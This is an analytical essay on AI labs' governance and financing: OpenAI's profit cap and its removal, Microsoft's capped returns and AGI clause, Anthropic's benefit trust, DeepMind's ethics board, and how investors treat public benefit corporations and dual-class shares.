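The brief's example of instalment costs was Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released something similar. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, doubts that such restraint costs much. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he noted that some of those behind OpenAI's 2019 warning about its language model GPT-2 later went to Anthropic, and summed up their approach as "scare, hype, release". If a lab gains more from the publicity around a delay than it loses in sales, a careless lab would delay too.

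Marcus has a point about GPT-2, which OpenAI wasn't selling. The publicity argument works less well for Claude, because Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage by letting OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT.

### The charge of lending legitimacy

Some critics in the AI safety community think the terms did more harm than good. They argue that people worried about AI could have treated any attempt to build very powerful systems as irresponsible and discouraged talented researchers from taking part. Instead, the most prominent funder in the field gave OpenAI money and joined its board. The critics say that many people who privately thought OpenAI was dangerous stopped saying so in public, and that some went to work there.

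Like Hoffman, one critic writing on a forum after Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 thought OpenAI had traded the board seat mainly for an endorsement. The critic argued that the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit and protected it from an influential group of potential opponents, whose approval it no longer needed once it was rich and famous. Another forum user said each organization was trying to capture the other, since Open Philanthropy wanted influence too.

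In 2017 Hoffman had also worried that the endorsement would mislead newcomers, rather than change the minds of people who already knew the field. A newcomer a year later, he feared, would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI, notice that the other groups it funded weren't objecting, and assume that everyone agreed.

An endorsement could easily have mattered more than the money. If it brought OpenAI 20 extra researchers whose work was worth $500,000 a year each, they would have contributed as much as the whole $30 million grant within three years. Governments might also regulate a lab less strictly if it has a reputation for trying hard to be responsible.

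But there is little evidence that the grant had this effect. One of Hoffman's readers asked why OpenAI would need Open Philanthropy's approval when it already had famous founders and, as far as the reader could tell, all the talent it wanted. Another participant couldn't think of anyone who had cited Open Philanthropy's involvement as a reason to trust OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known researchers who worried about AI, were already working there before the grant.

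A calculated trade also fits badly with Moskovitz's recollection, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, that Altman would have been happy to take no for an answer. A good negotiator might have looked relaxed either way, but in 2017 Altman was co-chair of the board and two years from becoming chief executive, so planning such a trade would have required a lot of foresight from one person.

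The charge is more plausible for the labs' structures as a whole than for this one grant. A lab can mention its nonprofit board or its trust to every applicant it interviews, long after a grant announcement has dropped out of the news. One forum user complained that researchers who care about alignment keep joining whichever company has the best reputation for safety, first OpenAI and now Anthropic. Anthropic's founders also came from the same community as many of the people they wanted to hire, so they knew what would appeal to those recruits.

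The terms could have sped up AI only if the people they attracted were also hard to replace. If a lab would otherwise have filled the same jobs with equally good researchers who cared less about safety, its reputation changed who worked there without speeding up its research.

### Careful staff as a safeguard

Defenders can accept that the terms mainly helped with recruitment and argue that this recruitment made the labs safer. Researchers, unlike directors, decide every day which tests to run and whether to report a strange result. A lab staffed by people who worry about AI will probably make many of those decisions better, even if its board never overrules anyone.

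Staff can also make a weak term binding. Suppose the lab with 200 researchers uses its override and ignores the trust. If the researchers took lower pay because of the trust, they can demand the full $1 million each or leave. Meeting that demand would cost the lab an extra $40 million a year. Even selfish managers would therefore keep a promise that no court would enforce, unless they expected to gain more than that by breaking it. Besley and Ghatak found that staff who share a mission make an organisation harder to change. They saw this mostly as a drawback, but it is useful if the change would be to abandon safety.

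Staff will enforce a lab's safety promise only if they notice that the lab has broken it, and only if safety is what they want to protect. Hwang and Lund describe how people outside management forced the charitable Hershey Trust to change course in 2002. The trust, which controls the Hershey chocolate company and funds a school for low-income children, was considering a $12.5 billion offer for its stake to secure the school's finances. The proposed sale alarmed the company's home town, where it employed about 6,200 people. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, a judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trust gave up. The residents' pressure protected local jobs, which were what mattered to them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff likewise used their power against the board to bring back Altman after it had dismissed him.

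Employees who own shares have another reason to side with management. Suppose one of the 200 researchers holds $5 million of the lab's stock, and a safety delay would cut the share price by 10%. The delay would cost that researcher $500,000, or two and a half times the yearly pay they gave up for the mission.

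## Who proposed the terms, and which investors refused them

Founders may have designed most of these terms themselves, with little involvement from funders, and commercial investors may have accepted them whenever they wanted the deal badly enough.

Suppose a venture fund can buy a stake in a lab for $100 million and values it at $130 million. If a proposed safety trust would cut that value by 10%, the stake is still worth $117 million, so the fund objects but still invests. If the fund valued the stake at only $105 million, the trust would reduce that to $94.5 million, which is below the price, and the fund would refuse to invest. A popular lab can therefore get commercial investors to accept terms that they would refuse from a struggling lab. Safety-motivated money should make the most difference to the terms of a lab that commercial investors don't much want.

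### DeepMind: Google made a promise, then refused independence

DeepMind's first backers had different motives. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the company raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the venture investor Peter Thiel, whose biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who feared the technology itself, also invested.

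No public document shows that any of the investors got a safety term in return. The terms came with DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014, and the founders seem to have been the ones who wanted them. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, spent much of 2013 negotiating. DeepMind had plenty of cash and Facebook had also been interested, so Hassabis was in a position to insist on them.

According to Hodson's mostly anonymous sources, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that senior London barristers had drafted. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. One source said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google. Another said all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the panel.

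Tallinn and the other early investors were selling their shares at this point, so they had no new money to offer in exchange for a safeguard. They may still have encouraged the founders to ask for one.

Google also gave up very little by signing the agreement in 2014. It covered AGI, which did not exist, and someone would have to decide when DeepMind had built it. A buyer who thought AGI was decades away had little reason to refuse almost any terms about it.

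Google never published the names of the board's members. Later press accounts describe one meeting, hosted by Musk at SpaceX in 2015, a few months before he helped found OpenAI as a rival. There is no sign that the board ever stopped or changed a project.

Another of DeepMind's safeguards ended when Google reorganised. In 2016 the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set up a health division. Because it handled patient data, he also set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. The panel closed when Google created its own health division in November 2018 and took over the DeepMind team.

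By then DeepMind's founders wanted the company to be independent, a much bigger demand than a review board. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and an early OpenAI donor, to pledge $1 billion towards this, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which drew on a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree.

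DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and at that rate Reid Hoffman's $1 billion pledge would have run out in less than three years. The company's main leverage was its staff, many of whom, Hodson reported, felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. But they needed salaries and computers, which Google was paying for.

Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out, or a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review their work, as Fudzilla (2021) also reported. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, sat on the board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was due to join.

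It is unclear whether the 2014 agreement survived this change. DeepMind has since lost more of its independence. By August 2026 Hassabis had given up the title of DeepMind chief executive, and nobody else had taken it. Google said his new role was an expanded one, but three engineers told Fortune that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

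The founders proposed DeepMind's terms. The commercial buyer accepted a promise about AGI that lay far in the future, but refused the term that would have made it give up control immediately.

### OpenAI: the founders chose a charity, and a donor wanted control

Emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that the nonprofit form was Sam Altman's idea. In May 2015 he proposed to Musk that a new lab's technology should belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while its staff were paid like startup employees. The following month he suggested five people to govern it, including Musk, Dustin Moskovitz and himself.

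Musk, OpenAI's most important donor, agreed to the nonprofit form at first but had doubts by November, a few weeks before the launch. He suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. He therefore did not make the nonprofit form a condition of his money, and would apparently have given to a more conventional company.

Musk had more effect on the size of the announcement. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. By OpenAI's account, he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

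The donors still made the nonprofit possible, even if they did not ask for it. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so no venture fund could have invested in the OpenAI of 2015. Without donors, Altman would have had to choose another structure or find a company willing to pay for the research.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed far more money than donors were giving and began to plan a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected that this could give one person absolute control over AGI. In September, Musk told them either to leave and start their own company or to commit to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed. He left the board in February 2018.

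Musk has argued in court that OpenAI broke the charitable promise on which he based his donations. OpenAI has used the emails to argue that he was happy with a for-profit as long as he ran it. On either account, Musk, who said he feared AI, offered money in return for control, and the founders refused because they feared what he might do with that control.

Another funder may have offered money for a different term that month. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and was close to Musk, wrote to Musk about a conversation in which Altman had said that Holden Karnofsky disliked the for-profit plan and might give much more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board with the 2017 grant. Altman mentioned $100 million.

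This is the closest a safety-motivated funder has come to offering OpenAI money in exchange for a particular organizational structure. The account is second-hand, though, and Karnofsky had not firmly committed to the offer. Open Philanthropy never made such a gift, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

### Anthropic: the trust began in the first round

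Anthropic's founders had their own reasons to care about who chose a lab's directors. Several had worked at OpenAI, where some of them had failed to persuade the board to remove Altman.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman attribute the company's structure to its founders, who believed that AI might soon be immensely powerful while few laws constrained the companies building it. The founders first made the company a public benefit corporation (PBC) and then added the trust. Morley and colleagues helped design it as Anthropic's lawyers, so they know how it came about, but they were also describing their own client's good intentions. They do not mention any investor asking for a trust.

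Anthropic created the trust's shares in its 2023 Series C round, but says its 2021 Series A documents already provided for an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time in between to improve the legal design and look for members.

This date supports the case for safety-motivated money, because Tallinn led the 2021 round and Moskovitz took part in it. They may have asked for the committee, or the founders may have arrived with a finished plan and chosen investors who would like it. Tallinn's stated aim of displacing investors who didn't care about safety fits either explanation.

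The committee was also easy to accept in 2021 because it would have no director for two years. Investors who joined in 2023 accepted something closer to a real transfer of power. The lead investor, Spark Capital, was an ordinary venture firm, and one of its partners, Yasmin Razavi, joined Anthropic's board.

The shareholders' override, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe for stockholders, gave commercial investors some protection. Shareholders who had held a big enough stake for long enough could also sue to enforce the trust's terms, and the company itself had picked the first trustees.

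*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, objected that outsiders could not judge the failsafe, which lets shareholders remove the trust, without knowing how large a majority it required. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held much of the stock, the essay argued, they might easily reach that majority. Whatever the threshold, commercial investors had agreed to a trust that shareholders could remove, which is much easier to accept than a permanent one.

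In 2022, Anthropic imposed a term on a funder by giving FTX shares without votes. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, supplied about $500 million of the $580 million Series B. Bankman-Fried supported effective altruism and said he cared about AI safety, so he looked like an investor who might have used a vote to protect it. Dario Amodei has since said that he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

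FTX collapsed that November. Its bankruptcy estate held roughly 8% of Anthropic and sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If the shares had carried votes, those votes could have passed first to those repaying FTX's creditors and then to the highest bidders, whether or not they shared the original funder's aims.

Google and Amazon also accepted very limited rights. Google invested $300 million in early 2023 and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September, but neither got a vote or a board seat. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's contract limits it to 15% of the company. Amazon took a mixture of preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Despite these limits, Google committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026.

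The two companies may have been glad to invest without votes, so their acceptance of the term doesn't show that they made a sacrifice for safety. Both sold Anthropic large amounts of computing power, so they could profit without a vote. Votes might also have brought trouble with competition regulators. Britain's competition authority examined both deals in 2024 and decided against a full investigation, finding in Google's case that the company had gained no material influence over Anthropic.

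### Labs with little or no safety-motivated money

If only safety-motivated funders accepted unusual terms, labs with ordinary backers should look like ordinary companies. Several of them have not.

Suleyman and Reid Hoffman started Inflection as a PBC in 2022. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its technology. The public purpose in Inflection's charter did not prevent Microsoft from taking most of what made the lab valuable.

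Thinking Machines, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, is also a PBC. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led its first round, worth $2 billion, before the company had a product. Murati reportedly has enough board votes to outvote all the other directors combined. Under that arrangement, the investors have even less say over the board than Anthropic's investors had, and nobody outside the company can check her.

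Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has an ordinary for-profit structure. It promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, yet it raised $1 billion within months from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others. Forgoing revenue for years could cost investors far more than PBC status does. They accepted the promise from a famous scientist, even though no trust or charity enforces it.

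By contrast, Musk's xAI had dropped its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, by May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round. Musk had set it up with that status in 2023. No published document shows that investors asked for the change, though the timing suggests they may have wanted it. Musk controlled the company and may have had his own reasons. xAI is also an awkward comparison because Musk has long said that he fears AI.

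The change attracted so little attention that Altman seems to have missed it. In May 2025, a year after xAI gave up the PBC form, he defended turning OpenAI's company into a PBC and called the form standard at other labs "like Anthropic and X.ai" (quoted in Chen and Mezzanotti, *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, 2026).

These companies raised money during an investment boom, when funds were competing to invest in AI. Ordinary startups from before the boom are a better guide to what a venture fund would have accepted from Anthropic in early 2021.

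### How venture funds treat public benefit corporations

Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, examined every Delaware PBC they could find with outside investment between 2013 and 2019. They got a list of PBCs from the state and matched it to a commercial database, which gave them 295 companies, 707 funding rounds and 1,076 investors.

They found that PBCs had raised more than $2.5 billion, mostly from conventional sources. Of the ten investors involved in the largest total rounds, nine were traditional profit-seeking firms, including Google's venture arm, Andreessen Horowitz and SoftBank. The tenth was the Omidyar Network, which invests for social benefit as well as profit.

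PBCs raised smaller rounds, however, and the gap grew as companies matured.

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture | $5 million | $21 million |

Dorff and colleagues suggest that investors may have limited their risk by putting less money into an unfamiliar kind of company. The later-stage figure is based on only 75 PBC rounds, and the companies may have differed in other ways. Still, PBCs tended to have smaller rounds even after the researchers controlled for stage, age, industry and year.

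A more serious limitation for identifying investors who refuse PBCs is that the comparison leaves out any fund that rejected every PBC it considered. The ordinary companies in it all had investors who had also funded at least one PBC.

Chen and Mezzanotti avoided this problem by starting from the companies. Among Delaware startups founded between 2013 and 2021, they found that 11.2% of PBCs and 5.6% of other companies raised venture capital within three years. The gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points when they compared companies founded in the same year and left out those that became PBCs later. It stayed about the same when they ignored rounds that included *impact investors*, who formally pursue social benefits alongside profit.

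This is hard to reconcile with the idea that venture funds shun PBCs, but it does not prove that becoming a PBC helps a company raise money. Founders who choose an unusual legal form may be more ambitious, or more likely to want venture capital, than the average founder who registers a business in Delaware. Chen and Mezzanotti also found that funded PBCs raised rounds of similar size to other startups. This conflicts with the earlier study, but their data cover more companies and run to 2024.

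The best evidence on who wants public benefit corporation (PBC) status comes from companies that converted to it. Among those that also raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after their first venture investment, when the investors could usually have vetoed the change. An unusually large number converted at the same time as the investment. Some funds may therefore have asked for PBC status, or at least welcomed it.

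Chen and Mezzanotti think funds with social aims create much of the demand. Venture firms invested more in PBCs after raising money for such aims, and less in states that had restricted public pension funds from considering social and environmental factors. So the preferences of the people supplying the money can affect which companies become PBCs, as defenders of safety-motivated funding would expect.

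These results, though, weaken the claim that AI labs needed safety-motivated funders to get PBC status. Venture funds had been backing PBCs for years before Anthropic's first round. The form also poses little risk to shareholders. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon doubted that it adds much, partly because shareholders can now abandon it more easily.

Large companies that already have shareholders have found it harder to become benefit corporations. The online marketplace Etsy held a private certification that would have required it to become one. After pressure from activist shareholders, Etsy gave up the certification in 2017, calling conversion complicated and untested for a public company. No funding round in Dorff and colleagues' sample exceeded $300 million, so the sample is of little use for judging a lab that needs billions.

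Such doubts persisted as Anthropic prepared to list. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth as an ordinary company, but its value rose from $965 billion in its last private round to roughly $1.5 trillion in late November 2026, so investors' enthusiasm outweighed any discount.

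### Investors who object to unequal votes and buy anyway

Shares with extra votes take power from outside investors much more directly than PBC status does. Big investors have campaigned against these shares for years. *Dual Class* (2025), a post on a site for company lawyers, describes the Investor Coalition for Equal Votes, which had just summarised the voting policies of 31 of the world's largest investors on these shares.

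The campaign has not stopped multi-class share structures from spreading. According to Ritter (2026), *Initial Public Offerings*, 37 of the 90 companies that listed in 2025 (41%) had more than one class of shares, as did 15 of the 31 technology companies (48%).

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, used their own database and put the 2025 figure nearer 35%. They found that the growth came mainly from founder-led, venture-backed technology companies. Venture investors in these companies had agreed to the arrangement, or at least failed to prevent it, before the companies went public.

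Investors seem to object less when markets are rising. Renaissance Capital, which follows new listings, considers unequal votes easier to sell in a boom. Ritter's numbers fit this quite well. Of the 311 companies that listed in 2021, 33% had unequal votes, compared with 21% of the 38 that listed in 2022. In 2017 investors bought shares in the social media company Snap that carried no votes at all, even though critics attacked the arrangement.

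Investors who accepted unequal votes despite their objections have not obviously lost money by it. Over three years, technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points on average, while those with a single class of shares trailed by about 2. The reason could be that the strongest companies can insist on the terms they like. Even so, these returns explain why a fund manager might dislike unequal votes in principle and still buy the stock.

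Unequal voting rights are also a poor substitute for a safety term, because they protect founders from shareholders whatever the founders want to do. Investors who accept a founder's extra votes trust that the founder wants to make them money, and they might be less willing to give the same votes to a charity.

### Which terms met resistance

Commercial investors have readily accepted PBC status and extra votes for founders, and some have accepted non-voting shares. These terms don't limit how much investors can earn. Investors have been less willing to permanently give up access to a company's technology or profits. Google would not give up control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's investors kept a way to change the trust. OpenAI's investors accepted a profit cap in 2019, but it was gone by 2025.

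The PBC form, the most common of these terms, therefore probably didn't require safety-motivated money. Such money more plausibly mattered in two cases. OpenAI could not have begun as an independent charity without donors, and Anthropic first wrote a benefit committee into its documents in a round led by a safety-motivated investor. There is no public evidence that the funders demanded the term in either case.

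Signed contracts would not settle the remaining disputes, because they record what the parties agreed to but not who asked for it. Drafts, minutes and private messages would be more useful.

| Disputed question | Documents that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Did early investors press DeepMind to ask Google for an ethics board? | Their correspondence with the founders in 2013; drafts of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement |
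| Did the ethics board ever review or restrict DeepMind's work? | Its membership list and minutes |
| Did Karnofsky offer money to keep OpenAI a nonprofit? | His messages with Altman from September 2017 |
| Who first proposed Anthropic's benefit committee? | The founders' plans from before they approached investors; drafts of the 2021 term sheet |
| Did Google or Amazon ask Anthropic for votes and fail to get them? | The first offers that each side made in 2023 |
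| Did investors want xAI to drop its public purpose? | Correspondence about the 2024 funding round |

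## The profit cap and the limits on Microsoft's rights

By October 2024, five years after the first investors accepted OpenAI's profit cap, new investors were investing on the condition that the company change its structure.

Much of the detail became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether his claims were valid, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

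### How the cap divided the money

OpenAI (2019) agreed on the cap with each investor in advance and also capped its staff's returns. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set a lower cap for later investors.

If an investor puts in *I*, the cap multiple is *m*, and the stake becomes worth *V*, the investor receives the lesser of two amounts:

payout = min(*V*, *m* × *I*)

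The nonprofit receives whatever is left of *V*. If a $10 million investment in the first round became worth $500 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it became worth $3 billion, the investor would get the maximum of $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

Very few investments return 100 times the money. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compared the cap to the return from backing a hugely successful company early. The cap's cost to an investor therefore depends on how likely they think a higher return is. The table gives invented odds for two people each considering a $10 million investment. One doubts that OpenAI will build AGI, and the other thinks it has a real chance.

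| What the stake becomes worth | Doubter's odds | Believer's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| $50 million | 17% | 17% |
| $500 million | 2.9% | 2% |
| $3 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Average value without a cap** | $26 million | $48.5 million |
| **Average value with a 100-times cap** | $24 million | $28.5 million |

The cap reduces the investment's average value by about 8% for the doubter and about 41% for the believer. A venture fund that thought AGI was a fantasy could accept the cap at almost no cost.

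OpenAI deliberately designed the cap to apply only to extraordinary profits. It said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. Until investors reach their cap, they gain as much from another dollar of profit as they would without a cap, so they have just as much reason to push the company to move quickly.

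### What Microsoft agreed to

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was the first big commercial test of the cap. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about the structure from Altman over dinner in late 2018. GeekWire reported that Scott testified the structure was "surprising and interesting" and unlike anything he had seen. But Google was ahead in AI, and Scott warned Microsoft's board that building a rival programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. The board approved the deal.

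The terms of that deal and the two that followed appear in a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Cap multiple | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6, then rising | $60 billion at first |

The three limits add up to $92 billion. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of that amount in a January 2023 memo to the board, and chief executive Satya Nadella confirmed the figures in court. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called the sum a target. It was also the most the contracts then allowed, so Microsoft was projecting that it would reach every cap.

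Microsoft did not find the cap much of a burden in 2019. Its chief financial officer wrote in an internal email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". At Microsoft's request, OpenAI left the multiple out of its public announcement, and outsiders were still guessing at it years later. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, put Microsoft's cap at 100 times, though the real cap was much stricter.

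The cap also covered only part of what Microsoft hoped to gain. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported Nadella's testimony that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Microsoft got a licence to sell products based on that technology, and OpenAI paid it for cloud computing. A venture fund with no cloud business would have had only the capped return, so Microsoft's acceptance of the cap is an imperfect guide to whether such a fund would have accepted it.

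The cap also did not stop Microsoft from pressing OpenAI to make money. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion in 2019, but the company invested only half, hoping the smaller sum would push OpenAI to commercialise. GeekWire, citing the notes of Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, reported that Altman told staff in 2022 that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue before it invested again. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort.

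### A cap that grew by 20% a year

OpenAI's first announcement suggested that the caps would fall, and for a while they did. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quoted Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was "single digits now", which fits Microsoft's multiple of six. The post also argued that OpenAI was less a "capped-profit company" than a company that negotiated a cap with each investor.

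The 2023 agreement let Microsoft's cap rise by 20% a year, starting in 2025. Ten increases would take it from $60 billion to about $370 billion. If the cap were fixed, the nonprofit would eventually collect as long as the company kept making money. But the nonprofit may never collect under a cap that grows this fast, because the cap can rise more quickly than the company pays its investors.

Investors also had priority over the nonprofit. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft would take 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit only 2% until all the outside investors had received their returns, a total of $261 billion. If those investors took everything except the nonprofit's 2%, OpenAI would have had to pay out about $266 billion to reach that total, including about $5 billion to the nonprofit. For comparison, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion.

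### Who would own AGI

A second limit on Microsoft's licence concerned control more directly. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman added that OpenAI could refuse to license even that technology if doing so went against its mission. The 2021 and 2023 agreements expanded Microsoft's rights to nearly everything OpenAI developed but still excluded AGI.

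OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft would then lose access to later models. On paper, a few part-time directors of a charity could end the most valuable right Microsoft had received for its $13 billion investment.

The power to declare AGI would have been awkward to use, though. Chan Loui asked who would tell the public that AGI existed when a profit-making company had every incentive to deny it. OpenAI's managers might also have had an incentive to declare it, because that would have freed them from sharing their best technology with Microsoft. Neither incentive is related to safety. Excluding Microsoft would have made AGI safer only if OpenAI then handled it more carefully.

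The board never declared AGI, but the possibility gave OpenAI bargaining power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed Microsoft's consent, because the 2019 agreement had given Microsoft a right to approve major decisions. Microsoft agreed to the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. In return, Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An independent panel would also have to confirm any declaration of AGI.

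The rest of the AGI clause lasted six more months. On 27 February 2026 the two companies said the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) read those words as the end of the clause, and GeekWire reported that the companies had removed it. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* said Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, though its rivals could now get one too.

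The April agreement also capped the total revenue that OpenAI would share, reportedly at $38 billion. OpenAI's company keeps any money above this limit, whereas money above the 2019 cap went to a charity first.

Microsoft gave up little by making its concession while AGI seemed far away, as Google had with its 2014 promise about DeepMind. As the technology improved, Microsoft negotiated its release from the concession.

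### How the cap came off

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to abandon the capped-profit structure. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reported that investors in two successive rounds could claw back a total of $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. Of this, $6.6 billion came from the October 2024 round, before the announcement, and the rest came from a round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank in spring 2025. SoftBank's deadline was the end of 2025.

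In May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, though it still planned to drop the profit cap. Investors had apparently demanded an end to the nonprofit's control, so keeping that control could have put all $26.6 billion at risk. But OpenAI argued that replacing investors' profit-sharing units with ordinary stock would meet their condition (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, *What OpenAI’s Governance Reversal Means*), and SoftBank's investment went ahead.

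This is useful evidence of the investors' priorities. When they could not get rid of both terms, they accepted a charity that appointed the company's directors, as long as nobody limited their profits. Chan Loui had suggested such a bargain in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, arguing that OpenAI could give investors ordinary shares and still leave the nonprofit in charge of safety decisions.

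Altman defended the change by saying that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", implying that OpenAI now had many strong competitors. But competition is an odd reason to remove a cap. If rivals make enormous profits less likely, the cap is less likely to matter, and investors should mind it less.

A better argument is that the structure was hard to manage. OpenAI had given different investors different multiples, with growing limits and a complicated order of payment, and such claims are hard to sell on a stock exchange. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* noted that the new structure opened the way to a listing. That difficulty explains why OpenAI wanted one simple class of shares, but not why investors' gains had to be unlimited, because OpenAI could have simplified its shares and given the nonprofit a much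 larger stake.

The timing suggests that investors also wanted the money, because the cap disappeared at about the time it was starting to limit their returns. The restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025, valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Microsoft's new 27% stake at $135 billion. Microsoft's old limits came to $92 billion, or about $110 billion if all of them had risen by 20% that year. Some of the first investors may have been near their limits too. A reader of the forum version of *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* pointed out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would give those investors 100 times their money. That ignores dilution. If later share sales had halved their stake, they would have needed a valuation of $600 billion.

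### What the nonprofit got for it

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, in the new company. OpenAI also promised the foundation more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The stake was worth about a thousand times what OpenAI's donors had given, a higher multiple than any investor's cap had allowed.

Whether this was a fair price depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The table compares the nonprofit's income under the 2023 terms with 26% of the same payouts. It assumes outside investors receive everything except the nonprofit's 2% until they reach their caps, and leaves out everyone who invested after 2023. The third column assumes every cap rises by 20% a year for ten years before OpenAI pays anyone, so investors collect about $1.6 trillion instead of $261 billion.

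| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's part, 2023 caps | Nonprofit's part, caps after ten years' growth | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $239 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2,739 billion | $1,384 billion | $780 billion |

Under the 2023 caps, the nonprofit would have been better off keeping its old rights if OpenAI ever paid out more than about $350 billion. After ten years of growth in the caps, the break-even point would have been about $2.2 trillion. The 20% rule had therefore greatly reduced the value of the nonprofit's old rights before anyone proposed abolishing the cap. The nonprofit gave up a claim on the proceeds of enormous success in return for a share of any success. That is a sensible trade for a charity that wants money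 to give away, but a much worse one for a charity whose founders created the cap because they thought enormous success was possible.

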